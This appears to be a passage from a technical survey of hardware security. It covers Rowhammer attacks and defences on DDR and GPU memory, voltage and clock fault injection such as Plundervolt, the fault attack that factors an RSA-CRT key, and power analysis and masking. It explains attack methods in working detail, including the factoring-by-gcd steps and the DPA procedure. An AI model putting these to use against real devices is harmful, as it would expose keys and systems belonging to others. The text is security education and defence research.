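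### Trackers and decoys

Manufacturers mostly chose a different approach called target row refresh (TRR), which many chips have used from DDR4 onwards. TRR looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours. This adds little overhead because it acts on only a few rows. However, TRR can track only a small number of rows, and manufacturers keep the details secret.

TRRespass, an attack from 2020, exploited this limit. It activated many rows at the same rate, so that the rows next to the victim did not stand out and decoy rows filled the tracker. Blacksmith, from 2022, activated the rows next to the victim more often than the decoys but timed the accesses so that the tracker still missed those rows. Lin and colleagues cite up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte of DDR4 memory with Blacksmith.

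DDR5 chips have more elaborate trackers. In 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Phoenix, an attack that defeated the trackers in chips from SK Hynix, one of the three large manufacturers. Phoenix has to keep its access patterns synchronized with the chip's refresh commands, and it corrects their timing when they drift. Antipov reports that the attack flipped bits in all 15 modules the team tested. It gained elevated privileges in 109 seconds on an ordinary PC with default settings.

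AMD responded with firmware that lets PC makers turn on another refresh scheme, Mixed Refresh Mode, and by October 2026 new firmware for a number of motherboards enabled it by default. It is unclear how much this mode slows memory, and the 8.4% figure does not apply because the mechanism is different. Some manually tuned memory may become unstable. Antipov also notes that nobody has confirmed a real-world Rowhammer attack on home computers, so owners risk these drawbacks to protect against an attack known only from the laboratory.

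These trackers are adequate for programs that happen to use a few rows heavily. On the graphics cards that Lin and colleagues studied, the tracker seems to act about once every 72 refresh intervals, or 137 microseconds. A bank can perform only about 2,500 activations in that time, so no row could reach 12,300 activations if the tracker picked the right row each time. An attacker has to make it pick the wrong row about 26 consecutive times, which is possible because the tracker follows fixed rules.

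### Counting every activation

Per-row activation counting (PRAC) keeps a counter for every row, so the chip can detect hammering without relying on guesses about which rows are being hammered. When a counter reaches a set limit, the chip signals the memory controller, which must pause normal traffic while the chip refreshes the row's neighbours. Accessing decoy rows doesn't help an attacker, because decoys cannot displace another row's counter.

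The guarantee holds because a victim row has only two immediate neighbours. If each neighbour can be activated at most L times before the chip refreshes the rows next to it, the victim is exposed to at most 2L activations between refreshes, whatever the access pattern. If no cell flips before T activations in total, any L below T/2 is safe. For T = 12,300, the chip must act before any row reaches 6,150 activations. In practice, the limit has to be somewhat lower because a few more activations may occur between the signal and the refresh.

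This is adversarial robustness against every possible access pattern, but it depends on two physical assumptions. The first is that the designer knows T. But in a related effect called RowPress, keeping a row open for a long time also disturbs its neighbours, so a cell may flip after far fewer activations than tests with short activations suggest. The second is that only immediate neighbours are at risk, and experiments described below show that this is not always true.

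JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, added PRAC to the DDR5 standard in 2024. The repairs vendors offered in 2026 used other methods. AMD changed its refresh mode, and NVIDIA told owners of its graphics cards to rely on error correction and on isolating untrusted programs. PRAC in graphics memory was still a future product, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

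### Error correction against random flips

Error-correcting memory was an attractive defence because it already existed. Servers and workstations commonly use a code that corrects one flipped bit in a word and detects two, called SECDED (single-error-correcting, double-error-detecting). Any two codewords differ in at least four bits, so after one flip the word is still closest to the right codeword. After two flips, it may be equally far from two codewords, so the decoder reports an error it cannot correct. Three flips can leave the word one flip away from a wrong codeword, in which case the decoder flips a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

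This is ample protection against random errors. If N bits flip at random places in a memory of W words, the expected number of words with two flips is about N²/(2W), and with three, about N³/(6W²). At the higher rate from Google's servers, a gigabyte, which contains 67 million 16-byte words, has about 14 errors a day. If the system corrects all single errors once a day, two errors will land in the same word about once in 1,900 years, and three about once in 30 billion years.

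Real flips can cluster, because one defective chip can produce many at once. But the calculation shows why engineers accepted a code that fails at three flips. Whether such a code is adequate depends heavily on the number of flips, because a hundred times as many produce ten thousand times as many double errors and a million times as many triple errors.

### GPUThor

The first attacks on graphics cards produced too few flips to threaten such a code. In 2025 a University of Toronto team used an attack called GPUHammer to flip bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. In a security notice that July, NVIDIA said the team's own paper had shown that error correction solved the problem, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). NVIDIA was right about that attack. On an A5000, the most vulnerable card the team later tested,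 GPUHammer flipped 658 bits in four banks. For that many flips, the formula above gives an expected 0.013 cases of two flips in the same word.

GPUThor, which members of the same team disclosed in August 2026, flips far more bits than GPUHammer. GPUHammer activated the row next to the victim only about once per refresh interval, the same rate as each decoy. This gave the row about 16,800 activations in a 32-millisecond window. Lin and colleagues measured thresholds of 12,300 to 15,800 on the four cards, so the count was barely high enough and only the weakest cells flipped.

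Repeating the access did not help, because the card merges repeated requests into one activation. The team found a form of request that the card does not merge, and timed the accesses to match the tracker's schedule. This raised the count to as many as 110,000 activations per window, at least seven times the threshold on every card.

With error correction off, the team hammered four banks on each card, one day per bank. The table compares the numbers of double and triple flips they found in 16-byte words with the numbers expected if the same flips had landed at random.

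| Card | Flipped bits | Double flips expected | Double flips found | Triple flips expected | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0.004 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0.004 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 | 0.50 | 2 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total | 188,584 | 335 | 387 | 0.53 | 2 |

The estimate is rough because it pools flips that the team found with different data in memory. Even so, the double flips exceed it by only about 15%, and two triple flips are not surprising when the expected number is 0.53. The flips seem to have landed almost independently of one another. The attack instead violated the assumption that flips are rare, producing so many that even independent ones often fell in the same word.

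Small manufacturing differences determine which cells are weak, and a weak cell tends to flip again when someone hammers the neighboring rows again. An attacker therefore doesn't have to choose where the flips land, and can instead search for a word that contains two or three weak cells and arrange for valuable data to be stored there. The attacker needs only one such word, even though two among tens of millions are negligible in an engineer's estimate of the average failure rate.

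The team could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not allow it. Hammering four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the error-correcting code detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. In August, The Hacker News had reported 11 detected errors and one silent corruption from hammering one bank for a day. In the silent case, the code treated three flips as a single error and flipped a fourth bit, as the theory predicts. The card counted this as a correction, and the program kept running.

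Attackers can exploit even a detected error. The card stops all programs when it finds one, but this takes up to 10 milliseconds, during which programs can still use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues found that 26 of the 94 detected errors fell in positions where they could corrupt a page table in a way useful to an attacker. After about four days of preparation, they gained full control of the host computer in under two minutes. With a detected error, this worked only if the host had turned off the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of its memory that a device can reach, but with the silent corruption it worked even with the IOMMU on.

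An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. Each detected error makes the card unusable until someone resets it. The researchers estimate that a cloud machine would be unavailable over a fifth of the time, assuming about one error per hour and 18 minutes for each reset. The card also replaces a row with a spare after each detected error. The A6000 ran out of spare rows in one bank within 18 hours, which qualified it for replacement under NVIDIA's policy on defective products.

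The attack flipped no bits on the cards with other memory types that the team tried, or on newer cards with GDDR6. The Next Web reports that there is no patch for the vulnerable cards and that a complete repair needs new hardware. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and silent corruption does not trigger row replacement.

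With a stronger code, an attacker would need to flip more bits. Lin and colleagues mention Chipkill, an existing code designed to survive the failure of a whole chip, but the current code already takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. They also mention memory integrity checks. A message authentication code would almost certainly detect a change no matter how many bits had flipped, but it could not restore the data.

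### A proof that distance protects

Physical separation can protect data no matter how many bits flip. If disturbance reaches only a few rows, an operating system can leave unused guard rows between an attacker's data and everyone else's, so that the flips occur in rows that store no data.

Berger and Naseredini proved that this works under stated conditions, and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step. They start from the usual mathematical description of a small programming language, where writing to a variable changes only that variable and reading changes nothing. They then add a random fault to each read or write, which may corrupt any location in a "victim set" around the one accessed.

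Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1 to y forever. In the usual description of the program, x stays at 1. But if x and y are stored in neighbouring memory rows, every access to y may corrupt x, and the probability that x is still 1 falls with each step.

The theorem applies to every admissible fault model, where "admissible" covers three conditions:

1. A fault changes nothing outside the victim set of the location accessed.
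2. No protected variable lies in the victim set of another.
3. The program reads and writes only protected variables.

Under these conditions, with probability one, the protected variables, the remaining program and the sequence of memory accesses are the same after any number of steps as they would be without faults. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. If the protected variables are correct before an access, the program does what it would have done without faults. The fault that follows can change only the victim set, which contains no protected variable, so the protected variables remain correct.

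The argument does not depend on how likely a flip is or whether flips are independent. It holds even under a fault model in which every access corrupts the whole victim set. It therefore establishes adversarial robustness, since an attacker could choose every flip within the victim sets and the result would still hold.

The model assumes that a fault does not depend on earlier accesses, but in real Rowhammer, charge loss builds up over many activations. This matters less than it might seem, because the theorem covers every outcome of a fault model that gives every possible corruption of the victim set some probability. Earlier accesses can change how likely each corruption is, but they cannot add a new one unless they let a flip land outside the victim set. Berger and Naseredini leave history-dependent faults to future work and expect their method to extend to them.

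### How far disturbance reaches

Lean cannot check the first condition because it is a claim about physics. Someone has to measure how far the disturbance reaches and define the victim sets to match.

Half-Double, an attack published in 2022, shows how such a measurement can mislead. It flips bits beyond the immediate neighbours by combining accesses to rows at different distances. A designer who tests one row at a time might see flips only in adjacent rows and leave one guard row between protected rows. Half-Double could then corrupt a protected row two rows away. This fault is not admissible for a layout with one guard row, so the theorem is still true but does not apply. Two guard rows restore the protection if no attack flips bits more than two rows away, and they leave one row in three usable.

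*ColumnDisturb* (Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) reports a disturbance that reaches thousands of rows instead of a few, in 216 DDR4 chips and four chips of HBM2, a stacked form of memory. The disturbance travels along the bitlines instead of between neighbouring rows. A bank is divided into blocks called subarrays, and each shares half of its bitlines with the subarray on either side. Activating one row, or keeping it open, therefore changes the voltage on bitlines that run through three subarrays, which can contain 3,072 rows in the chips tested.

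The effect is weak so far. Bits flipped within the normal 64-millisecond refresh window in only one module, after 63.6 milliseconds. In the others, the researchers had to delay refreshing to see flips. But the effect worsens as cells shrink, and the first flip came up to five times sooner in the newer chips they tested.

Full separation would then be impractical, because very little memory could hold protected data. The theorem allows every access to cause a fault, so it requires even a single program's variables to be separated from one another. If one row can disturb its own subarray and the two beside it, only one row in every two subarrays can hold protected data. With 1,024 rows in a subarray, that is one row in 2,048. Protecting users from one another takes much less memory, since one unused subarray between them is enough, but it does not protect users from their own programs.

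ColumnDisturb also undermines PRAC, because a chip that refreshes only the immediate neighbours when a counter reaches its limit leaves thousands of other disturbed rows without a refresh. Yüksel and colleagues estimate that refreshing all of memory often enough to prevent ColumnDisturb in future chips would cut throughput by 42%. They propose refreshing only the rows at risk, which removes about 70% of that loss. *ColumnKeeper* (2026) focuses on defences with lower overhead.

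Even with the right radius, an operating system needs information about which rows are physically close. Manufacturers do not publish the layout, and chips may remap rows internally, so rows with adjacent addresses may not be physically adjacent.

Theory does not yet provide a firm upper limit on the radius either. Mutlu (2026), in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, identifies where existing device models differ from measurements of Rowhammer and RowPress, including in how many bits flip and how many activations are needed, and presents simulations that fit the measurements better. For now, a designer has to take the radius from tests on real chips, which can show only that disturbance reaches at least a certain distance.

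## Faults induced by changing a processor's voltage or clock

Rowhammer corrupts data in memory, whereas an attacker who can change a processor's supply voltage or clock frequency can corrupt the calculation itself. Encrypting and authenticating the memory does not help, because the result is already wrong when the processor stores it.

### Setup time and timing margin

A processor consists largely of registers, which hold bits, and logic gates, which compute new bits from them. At each edge of a clock signal, every register captures the value at its input and passes it to the gates that follow. Signals take different routes through these gates, so an output may change several times before it settles. Programmers can ignore this as long as every output settles before the next clock edge.

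A register also needs its input to be stable for a short time before the edge, called the setup time. The clock period T must therefore satisfy

T ≥ t_register + t_logic + t_setup,

where t_register is the time a register takes to output a newly captured value, and t_logic is the delay along the slowest path through the gates. If the period is too short, a register may capture an old or unfinished value. Noise margins offer no protection, because the captured voltage can be a perfectly valid 0 or 1.

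Consider a processor with a 2 GHz clock, which has a period of 500 picoseconds. Suppose that at 1.0 V its slowest path needs 40 + 350 + 30 = 420 picoseconds, which leaves a timing margin of 80. At a lower voltage, transistors deliver less current and take longer to charge the wires and gates they drive. A common approximation makes the delay proportional to

V/(V − V_t)^1.3,

where V_t is the voltage at which a transistor starts to conduct. If V_t is 0.35 V, lowering the supply to 0.9 V makes every delay 12% longer. The path then needs 470 picoseconds and still works. At 0.8 V it needs 542 and fails. A shorter path that needs 300 picoseconds at 1.0 V would keep working down to about 0.67 V, so over a wide range of voltages the slowest operations fail while the rest of the processor works normally. Raising the clock frequency has a similar effect. At 1.0 V, the slowest path fails above 2.38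 GHz.

*Chypnosis* (2025) measured how lowering the voltage of a programmable chip affected a clock counter on it. Above 0.85 V, the counter worked at every frequency up to 150 MHz. As the voltage fell below that level, the counter failed first at the highest frequencies.

Designers leave a timing margin to allow for heat, ageing and differences between chips. But a generous margin wastes power, because a chip's switching power is proportional to fV², where f is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. At a fixed frequency, lowering the voltage by 10% saves 19% of that power. Manufacturers have therefore narrowed the margins, and modern processors adjust voltage and frequency to suit the workload. Software can make these adjustments, so an attacker who controls that software can remove the margin instead of waiting for a disturbance large enough to exceed it.

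### CLKSCREW and Plundervolt

Normally, only privileged software such as the operating system can change a processor's voltage or clock. On an ordinary computer, an attacker with that much control has little need for faults. But some processors have protected areas meant to keep data secret even from the operating system. ARM's version is TrustZone, and Intel's is SGX, which runs protected programs called enclaves.

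In 2017, Adrian Tang and colleagues presented CLKSCREW, which attacked TrustZone on a Nexus 6 phone by raising the clock frequency. According to *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020), CLKSCREW extracted keys from a program that used the AES cipher. It also defeated a digital signature check, which let the attackers run their own program inside TrustZone.

Plundervolt attacks SGX by lowering the processor's voltage. Murdock and colleagues used an undocumented Intel processor register that changes the voltage in steps of about 1 mV. They fixed the clock frequency, lowered the voltage just before an enclave ran and restored it afterwards. Brief reductions of 100 to 260 mV were enough to cause faults, and the attack needed no physical access to the machine.

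Multiplications went wrong, but the researchers could not produce errors in additions, shifts or bitwise operations. They suggest that multiplication circuits have longer paths, which fits the inequality above. On one processor running at 2 GHz, they repeated a multiplication until its result was wrong:

| Reduction in voltage | Multiplications until a fault |
|---|---|
| 130 mV | 1,000,000,000 |
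| 131 mV | 100,000,000 |
| 132 mV | 10,000,000 |
| 141 mV | 1,000,000 |
| 146 mV | 500,000 |
| 161 mV | crash before any fault |

Even 130 mV below its normal voltage, this processor made only about one error in a billion multiplications, so small everyday fluctuations are harmless. An attacker has a window of about 30 mV between the first faults and a crash. The window varies with temperature and between chips, even of the same model. One processor needed a reduction of 250 mV to produce faults at 47 °C and 270 mV at 39 °C.

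Murdock and colleagues used the faults to recover a full AES key from an enclave in a couple of minutes. They also broke a program that had no bugs and no cryptography. It looked up software authors in a list of about 530,000 approved entries, finding each entry's address by multiplying its position in the list by 33 bytes. A fault in the multiplication flipped the highest bits of the product, so the address pointed outside the enclave, to memory where the attacker had put a fake entry. This almost always worked within 100 tries. However, the researchers wrote the program for the demonstration, and its output showed which entry it was checking, which a real attacker would have to infer from other clues.

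### How one faulty signature reveals an RSA key

In some calculations, a single error is enough to expose the secret they use. The best-known example concerns RSA, a widely used signature scheme. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton first published it in 1997 and describe it in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001).

An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a number N, which is the product of two secret primes p and q. The owner signs a message m, represented as a number below N, by computing S = m^d mod N, where d is a secret exponent and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that S^e mod N equals m. The scheme is secure only if nobody else can factor N, because anyone who knows p and q can compute d.

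Most implementations compute the signature modulo p and modulo q separately, then combine the two remainders using the Chinese remainder theorem, which guarantees that exactly one number from 0 to N − 1 has both. This is about four times as fast as working modulo N directly.

Take N = 143 = 11 × 13, e = 7, d = 103 and m = 9.

1. Modulo 11, the signature is 9^103 mod 11 = 3.
2. Modulo 13, it is 9^103 mod 13 = 9.
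3. The only number below 143 with these two remainders is 113, so S = 113.

Now suppose that a fault changes the remainder modulo 11 from 3 to 5. The device combines 5 and 9 and outputs 126. The correct and faulty signatures still have the same remainder modulo 13, so their difference is a multiple of 13. An attacker who has both can compute their difference's greatest common divisor with N:

gcd(113 − 126, 143) = 13.

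Dividing 143 by 13 gives the other prime, 11. A computer can find a greatest common divisor in a fraction of a second even when N has thousands of bits.

Arjen Lenstra pointed out that an attacker who knows the message does not need the correct signature. Raising the faulty signature to the public exponent gives 126^7 mod 143 = 113, which happens to equal the correct signature. This number agrees with the message, 9, modulo 13 but not modulo 11, so gcd(9 − 113, 143) is again 13.

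The attacker does not have to control which wrong remainder the fault produces, since any of the ten wrong remainders modulo 11 would have revealed the factor 13. But the fault must change only one of the two remainders. If it had also changed the remainder modulo 13 from 9 to 8, the device would have output 60, and the attacker would have learned nothing from gcd(113 − 60, 143) = 1.

Murdock and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked an RSA enclave. Keeping the voltage 225 mV too low throughout the calculation produced useless faults, presumably because both halves were wrong. They then used a second thread to restore the voltage after a third of the running time, and a single faulty signature was enough to factor a 2,048-bit N.

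Faults can also expose the key when an implementation does not use the Chinese remainder theorem, but Boneh and colleagues estimated this takes about 1,000 faulty signatures for a 1,024-bit N.

### Random faults and deliberate ones

A random fault in an ordinary program usually does much less damage. It may change a value that the program never uses again, crash the program, or produce an obviously wrong result that somebody discards. To expose an RSA key, a fault has to occur while the program is signing and corrupt only one remainder. If a server spends one millisecond of every minute signing, only one random fault in 60,000 occurs during signing.

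Someone must also obtain the faulty signature and recognise that it is useful. Boneh and colleagues warned that this could happen without tampering. A certificate authority, which vouches for the keys of websites and other parties, might make a rare computing error and issue a certificate with a bad signature. One such certificate could be enough to expose the authority's private key. An error rate that is acceptable when an error only means repeating a calculation may therefore be far too high for signing.

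An attacker who induces faults can start the signing operation at will and try again after each failure. Most attempts achieve nothing, because the change in voltage must come at the right moment and be strong enough to alter the calculation without crashing the device. *GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for settings that work. The system varies the voltage, timing and length of a pulse on a circuit board's power supply, and learns from every outcome. For example, a crash suggests that the pulse was too strong, while a normal run suggests that it was too weak or badly timed.

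*Hardware voltage glitching with success in seconds* (Laskov, 2026) reports tests of a new voltage-glitching system on three boards of the same model. The system found a useful fault in every trial against AES encryption, a password check and a program loop. It took 2.7 to 5.2 seconds for AES and 34 to 142 seconds for the password check. Two standard optimization methods found no useful fault in the password check within 5,000 attempts.

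### Checking the signature before releasing it

Boneh and colleagues recommended that a device check each result before releasing it. In the example, the device would compute 126^7 mod 143, get 113 instead of 9, and withhold the signature. Each message has exactly one valid RSA signature below N, so the check catches every wrong signature, whatever fault produced it. Checking makes signing adversarially robust as long as the attacker can cause faults only in the signing calculation.

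The check takes little computation when e is small. With the common choice e = 65,537, it takes 17 multiplications, compared with thousands for signing. According to Murdock and colleagues, some cryptographic libraries already checked signatures by default, but Intel's library for enclaves did not give its signing function the public key needed for the check.

The weak point is the comparison at the end. Rauzy and Guilley (2014), in *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA*, note that an attacker could target it with a separate fault. One fault would then corrupt the signature, and a second would make the device accept it.

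If two such faults occur by chance, independently and each with probability 10⁻¹² per signature, the probability of both is 10⁻²⁴. But if an attacker's equipment can produce each fault once in 100 tries, it produces both about once in 10,000 tries, which takes about 17 minutes at ten tries a second. The check slows the attack, but it is a guarantee only if the attacker cannot cause a second fault.

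Other checks do not need e. Adi Shamir's method uses a small prime r and calculates modulo p × r and q × r, so the two results should agree modulo r. With r = 7, the example gives 58 modulo 77 and 9 modulo 91, which both leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The device then reduces 58 modulo 11 to get 3 and combines this with 9 as before. If a fault changes the 3 to a 5 before they are combined, the output is again 126, but the check still passes because it compares only 58 and 9.

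Rauzy and Guilley used a program to look for such gaps systematically, and found many attacks on Shamir's method. They proved that, in their model, a later method by Christian Aumüller and colleagues resists every attack with one fault. It also resists two faults, but only against the weaker attacker that Aumüller's team assumed. In a companion paper, *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant's Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack* (2014), Rauzy and Guilley showed that Vigilant's method was broken in its original form.

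Such proofs apply to a real device only if their fault model includes every fault that can occur in its hardware. *SoK* (2025), a survey of fault attacks, finds a critical gap between hardware faults and the models software tools use to represent them. Tools also differ in how many faults they cover. *InjectV* (2026), which simulates attacks on RISC-V processors, leaves multiple faults to future work.

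Checks become harder to apply outside cryptography. Murdock and colleagues counted 23 multiplications in the supporting code of a minimal enclave built with Intel's tools, and 203 in Microsoft's equivalent, and each might need its own check. They suggest a more general defence, in which the processor runs every instruction twice and stops if the results differ. This works if the attacker is unlikely to cause the same error both times. That may not hold, because in their own experiments low voltage often flipped exactly the same bits in repeated runs. Duplication, like von Neumann's majority vote, gives much less protection when the copies fail together.

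### Taking away control of the voltage

In December 2019, Intel released updates that stop software from lowering the voltage by locking it to its default settings (The Hacker News, 2019). Intel also changed attestation, the process by which a remote user verifies an enclave before trusting it with secrets, so that the user receives a warning if the machine still lets software control the voltage.

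Murdock and colleagues had recommended disabling the control, but many owners use it to lower the voltage to save power and reduce heat. Less drastic fixes also have drawbacks. The processor could restore the normal voltage whenever an enclave starts, but its cores share one supply, so a program on another core could then lower it again. Intel could allow only reductions known to be safe, but the safe limit depends on the individual chip, its frequency, its temperature and its age.

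The software lock does not stop an attacker who can reach the circuit board, because they can change the voltage without using the processor's voltage register. The processor requests its voltage from a separate regulator chip, and Murdock and colleagues warned that these requests appeared to have no authentication. *VoltPillager* exploited this with a low-cost device that sends its own messages to the regulator, and recovered keys from SGX enclaves.

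Some chips are designed to detect faults instead. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller has detectors for timing disturbances caused by changes to its clock or power supply, and the company revised the chip after a public hacking challenge. In September 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described an attack on the revised version. Laser pulses aimed at two places on the chip re-enabled a debugging feature that was meant to be permanently disabled, and the team used it to read a stored secret. The attack requires physical access, destructive preparation and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment.

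Intel's researchers have also looked for ways to cause such faults with software alone. *Software-based Thermal Glitching* (Andriesse and Roggel, January 2026) describes attempts to do so with heat, which, like low voltage, can slow signals. A program can heat part of a processor by running demanding calculations there. The researchers first tried heating it in bursts of about a millisecond, short enough to fall between temperature sensor readings. This failed because heat built up from one burst to the next until the sensors detected it and the processor adjusted.

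They are now testing steady temperature differences across the chip combined with sudden surges in power use, which briefly lower the voltage. They write "we don't know yet" about whether heat can produce useful faults. Simulation cannot answer this because there are too many combinations of voltage, frequency and temperature to cover, and because simulations rely on simplified models of the chip.

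## Cryptographic hardware and software proved not to leak secrets

A device can leak its key even when no fault attack makes it compute a wrong result, because its power consumption and running time depend on the data it handles. These are side channels, physical or timing effects that carry information an abstraction treats as unavailable.

Cryptographic theory treats a device as a black box that takes in a message, puts out a ciphertext and reveals nothing else. Since the early 2000s, researchers have replaced this abstraction with leakage models, formal statements of what an observer of the device can learn, and have proved hardware and software secure under them. The proofs were correct, but attackers have since recovered secrets from some of these systems by using effects that the leakage models left out.

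### How power consumption reveals a key

A logic gate draws current when its output switches, so a chip's power consumption depends slightly on its data. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun described how to extract keys from this dependence. They put a small resistor in a smart card's power line and recorded the voltage across it, which is proportional to the current. Some secrets were visible in a single recording. For example, if a program branches on a key bit, the two branches produce different patterns.

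The effect of a single bit of data is much smaller. On one card it was about 40 microamps, several times less than the ordinary variation in the current at that moment. To find it, the attacker combines many recordings. The method works as follows for DES, a cipher with a 56-bit key:

1. Record the power consumption during m encryptions, along with the resulting ciphertexts.
2. Guess six bits of the key. For each ciphertext, use the guess to calculate one bit that the card must have handled during the last round of encryption.
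3. Sort the recordings into two groups according to whether that bit is 0 or 1, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

If the guess is wrong, the calculated bit is right only about half the time, so the groups are effectively random and the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero. If the guess is right, the difference shows a spike wherever the card handled that bit. Each set of six key bits has only 64 possible values to test, and eight sets give 48 bits of the key. The attacker can find the other eight bits by trying all 256 possibilities.

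If the noise in one recording is s and the effect of the bit is δ, the noise in the difference between the two averages is about 2s/√m. When s is five times δ, 10,000 recordings reduce that noise to a tenth of δ. Averaging protected the wire with a hundred neighbours, but here it helps the attacker because it reduces the noise without reducing the effect of the bit.

Adding noise to a device delays the attack but does not prevent it. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of recordings the attacker needs. Kocher and colleagues extracted keys from almost 50 products and recommended that designers specify how much leakage their cryptography can tolerate.

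### Masking and the probing model

*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) gave such a specification. The paper argued that shielding and similar measures stop only the side channels a designer has thought of, and called the rest a "risk of the unknown". Its model limits how much information leaks, however it leaks. In this probing model, an observer may choose any t wires of a circuit and read their exact values during each clock cycle.

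The defence is masking, which splits every secret bit into random shares. With two shares, a secret bit a becomes a random bit a₁ and a second bit a₂ = a ⊕ a₁. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever a is, but together they give a = a₁ ⊕ a₂. The circuit has to calculate with the shares without combining them.

An exclusive-or is easy, because the circuit can process each share separately. Multiplying two secret bits a and b is harder, since the product involves every pair of shares:

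ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂.

Adding the first two terms would be a mistake. Their sum is a₁(b₁ ⊕ b₂) = a₁b, which is always 0 if b is 0 but is 1 half the time if b is 1. A single probe on that wire would reveal information about b. The circuit therefore draws a fresh random bit r and calculates

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ (r ⊕ a₁b₂)

c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ (r ⊕ a₂b₁).

The two copies of r cancel, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = ab. For example, let a = b = 1, with shares a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, and let r = 1. Then c₁ = 0 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 0) = 1 and c₂ = 0 ⊕ (1 ⊕ 1) = 0, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = 1 = ab.

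No single wire reveals anything about a or b. A product such as a₁b₂ is 1 with probability 1/4 whatever the values of a and b, because a₁ and b₂ are independent random bits. Every wire after r is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But an observer with two probes can recover a by reading a₁ and a₂.

Ishai and colleagues extended this construction to any number of probes. They proved that any circuit of n gates has a masked version, with on the order of nt² gates, in which an observer who reads up to t wires learns nothing about the secret. The proof shows how to simulate the observer's readings without knowing the secret, so the readings contain no information about it, and more computing power does not help the observer. The masked circuit is therefore adversarially robust, where A is the set of all choices of t wires.

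### Glitches

The model gives each wire one value per clock cycle, but a real gate's output may switch several times before it settles. Engineers call the extra switches glitches. They do not affect the result if the timing margin is large enough, but each one consumes power.

In the two-share example, if all signals start at 0 and r arrives last, the wire for c₁ carries a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ = a₁b until r arrives. This is the value that r was meant to hide. If b is 0, the wire stays at 0 until r arrives and then switches if r is 1, which averages half a switch per calculation. If b is 1, the wire also switches before r arrives whenever a₁ is 1, which raises the average to one switch. The settled value of c₁ is still random, but the average power consumption reveals b.

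In *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations* (2005), Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald tested this on a chip they had designed. The chip could perform AES encryption without masking or with either of two masking schemes. The researchers had helped design one of these schemes, which came with a proof that all its intermediate results were independent of the data.

The first attack targeted the register that holds the settled result of each round of encryption, and masking worked as intended. The second targeted the S-boxes, the circuits that perform the nonlinear step of AES. In a simulation, the output of an unmasked S-box took 11 wrong values before settling on the right one. The table gives the number of power measurements needed to recover a byte of the key.

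| Target | No masking | Scheme by Oswald and colleagues | Scheme by Akkar and Giraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 120,000 | not recovered with 1,000,000 | not recovered with 1,000,000 |
| S-box | 25,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 |

The S-box attack needed only a fifth more measurements against the scheme with the proof than against no masking. To check that glitches were responsible, the team simulated that scheme's S-box again without signal delays. The number of times signals switched no longer depended on the data, which is what the proof implied.

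The attack required a good prediction of the glitches. The researchers got one by simulating the chip from its detailed layout, which an outside attacker usually lacks. Simpler predictions failed against the masked S-boxes even with a million measurements. Still, a year later Mangard and Schramm concluded in *Pinpointing the Side-Channel Leakage of Masked AES Hardware Implementations* that glitches were the biggest practical threat to masked hardware.

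### Threshold implementations and the robust probing model

Predicting every glitch is impractical, because glitches depend on the exact length of every wire. Nikova, Rechberger and Rijmen (2006) proposed threshold implementations, which make the prediction unnecessary. With three shares, a threshold implementation calculates the product ab in three separate blocks:

c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

c₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

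c₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁.

The first block never receives a₁ or b₁, the second never receives a₂ or b₂, and the third never receives a₃ or b₃. Any glitches inside a block can therefore depend on only two of the three shares of each secret, and two shares reveal nothing about the secret. The designer must also add another shared value or fresh random bits so that the output shares are properly random for the next step. Nikova, Rijmen and Schläffer later simulated a three-share S-box of another cipher, Noekeon, and found that it resisted power analysis even with glitches.

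The guarantee covers an attacker who averages power measurements, as Kocher and colleagues did, but Vaudenay pointed out that it does not cover one who squares each measurement before averaging. The average total power is the sum of the blocks' averages, none of which depends on the secret. But squaring the total produces terms that multiply one block's consumption by another's, and these can depend on the secret because any two blocks together handle all three shares. The guarantee also does not automatically extend to several such circuits connected in series.

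Faust, Grosso and colleagues, in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults*, brought these problems back into the probing model in 2018. Their robust probing model gives the observer more information for each probe, to account for three physical effects:

- **Glitches:** a probe on the output of a block reveals all of the block's inputs.
- **Transitions:** a probe on a memory cell reveals two consecutive values. If a₂ overwrites a₁ in a register, the power consumed depends on whether the bit changes, which is a₁ ⊕ a₂ = a.
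- **Couplings:** a probe on a wire also reveals the values on c neighbouring wires.

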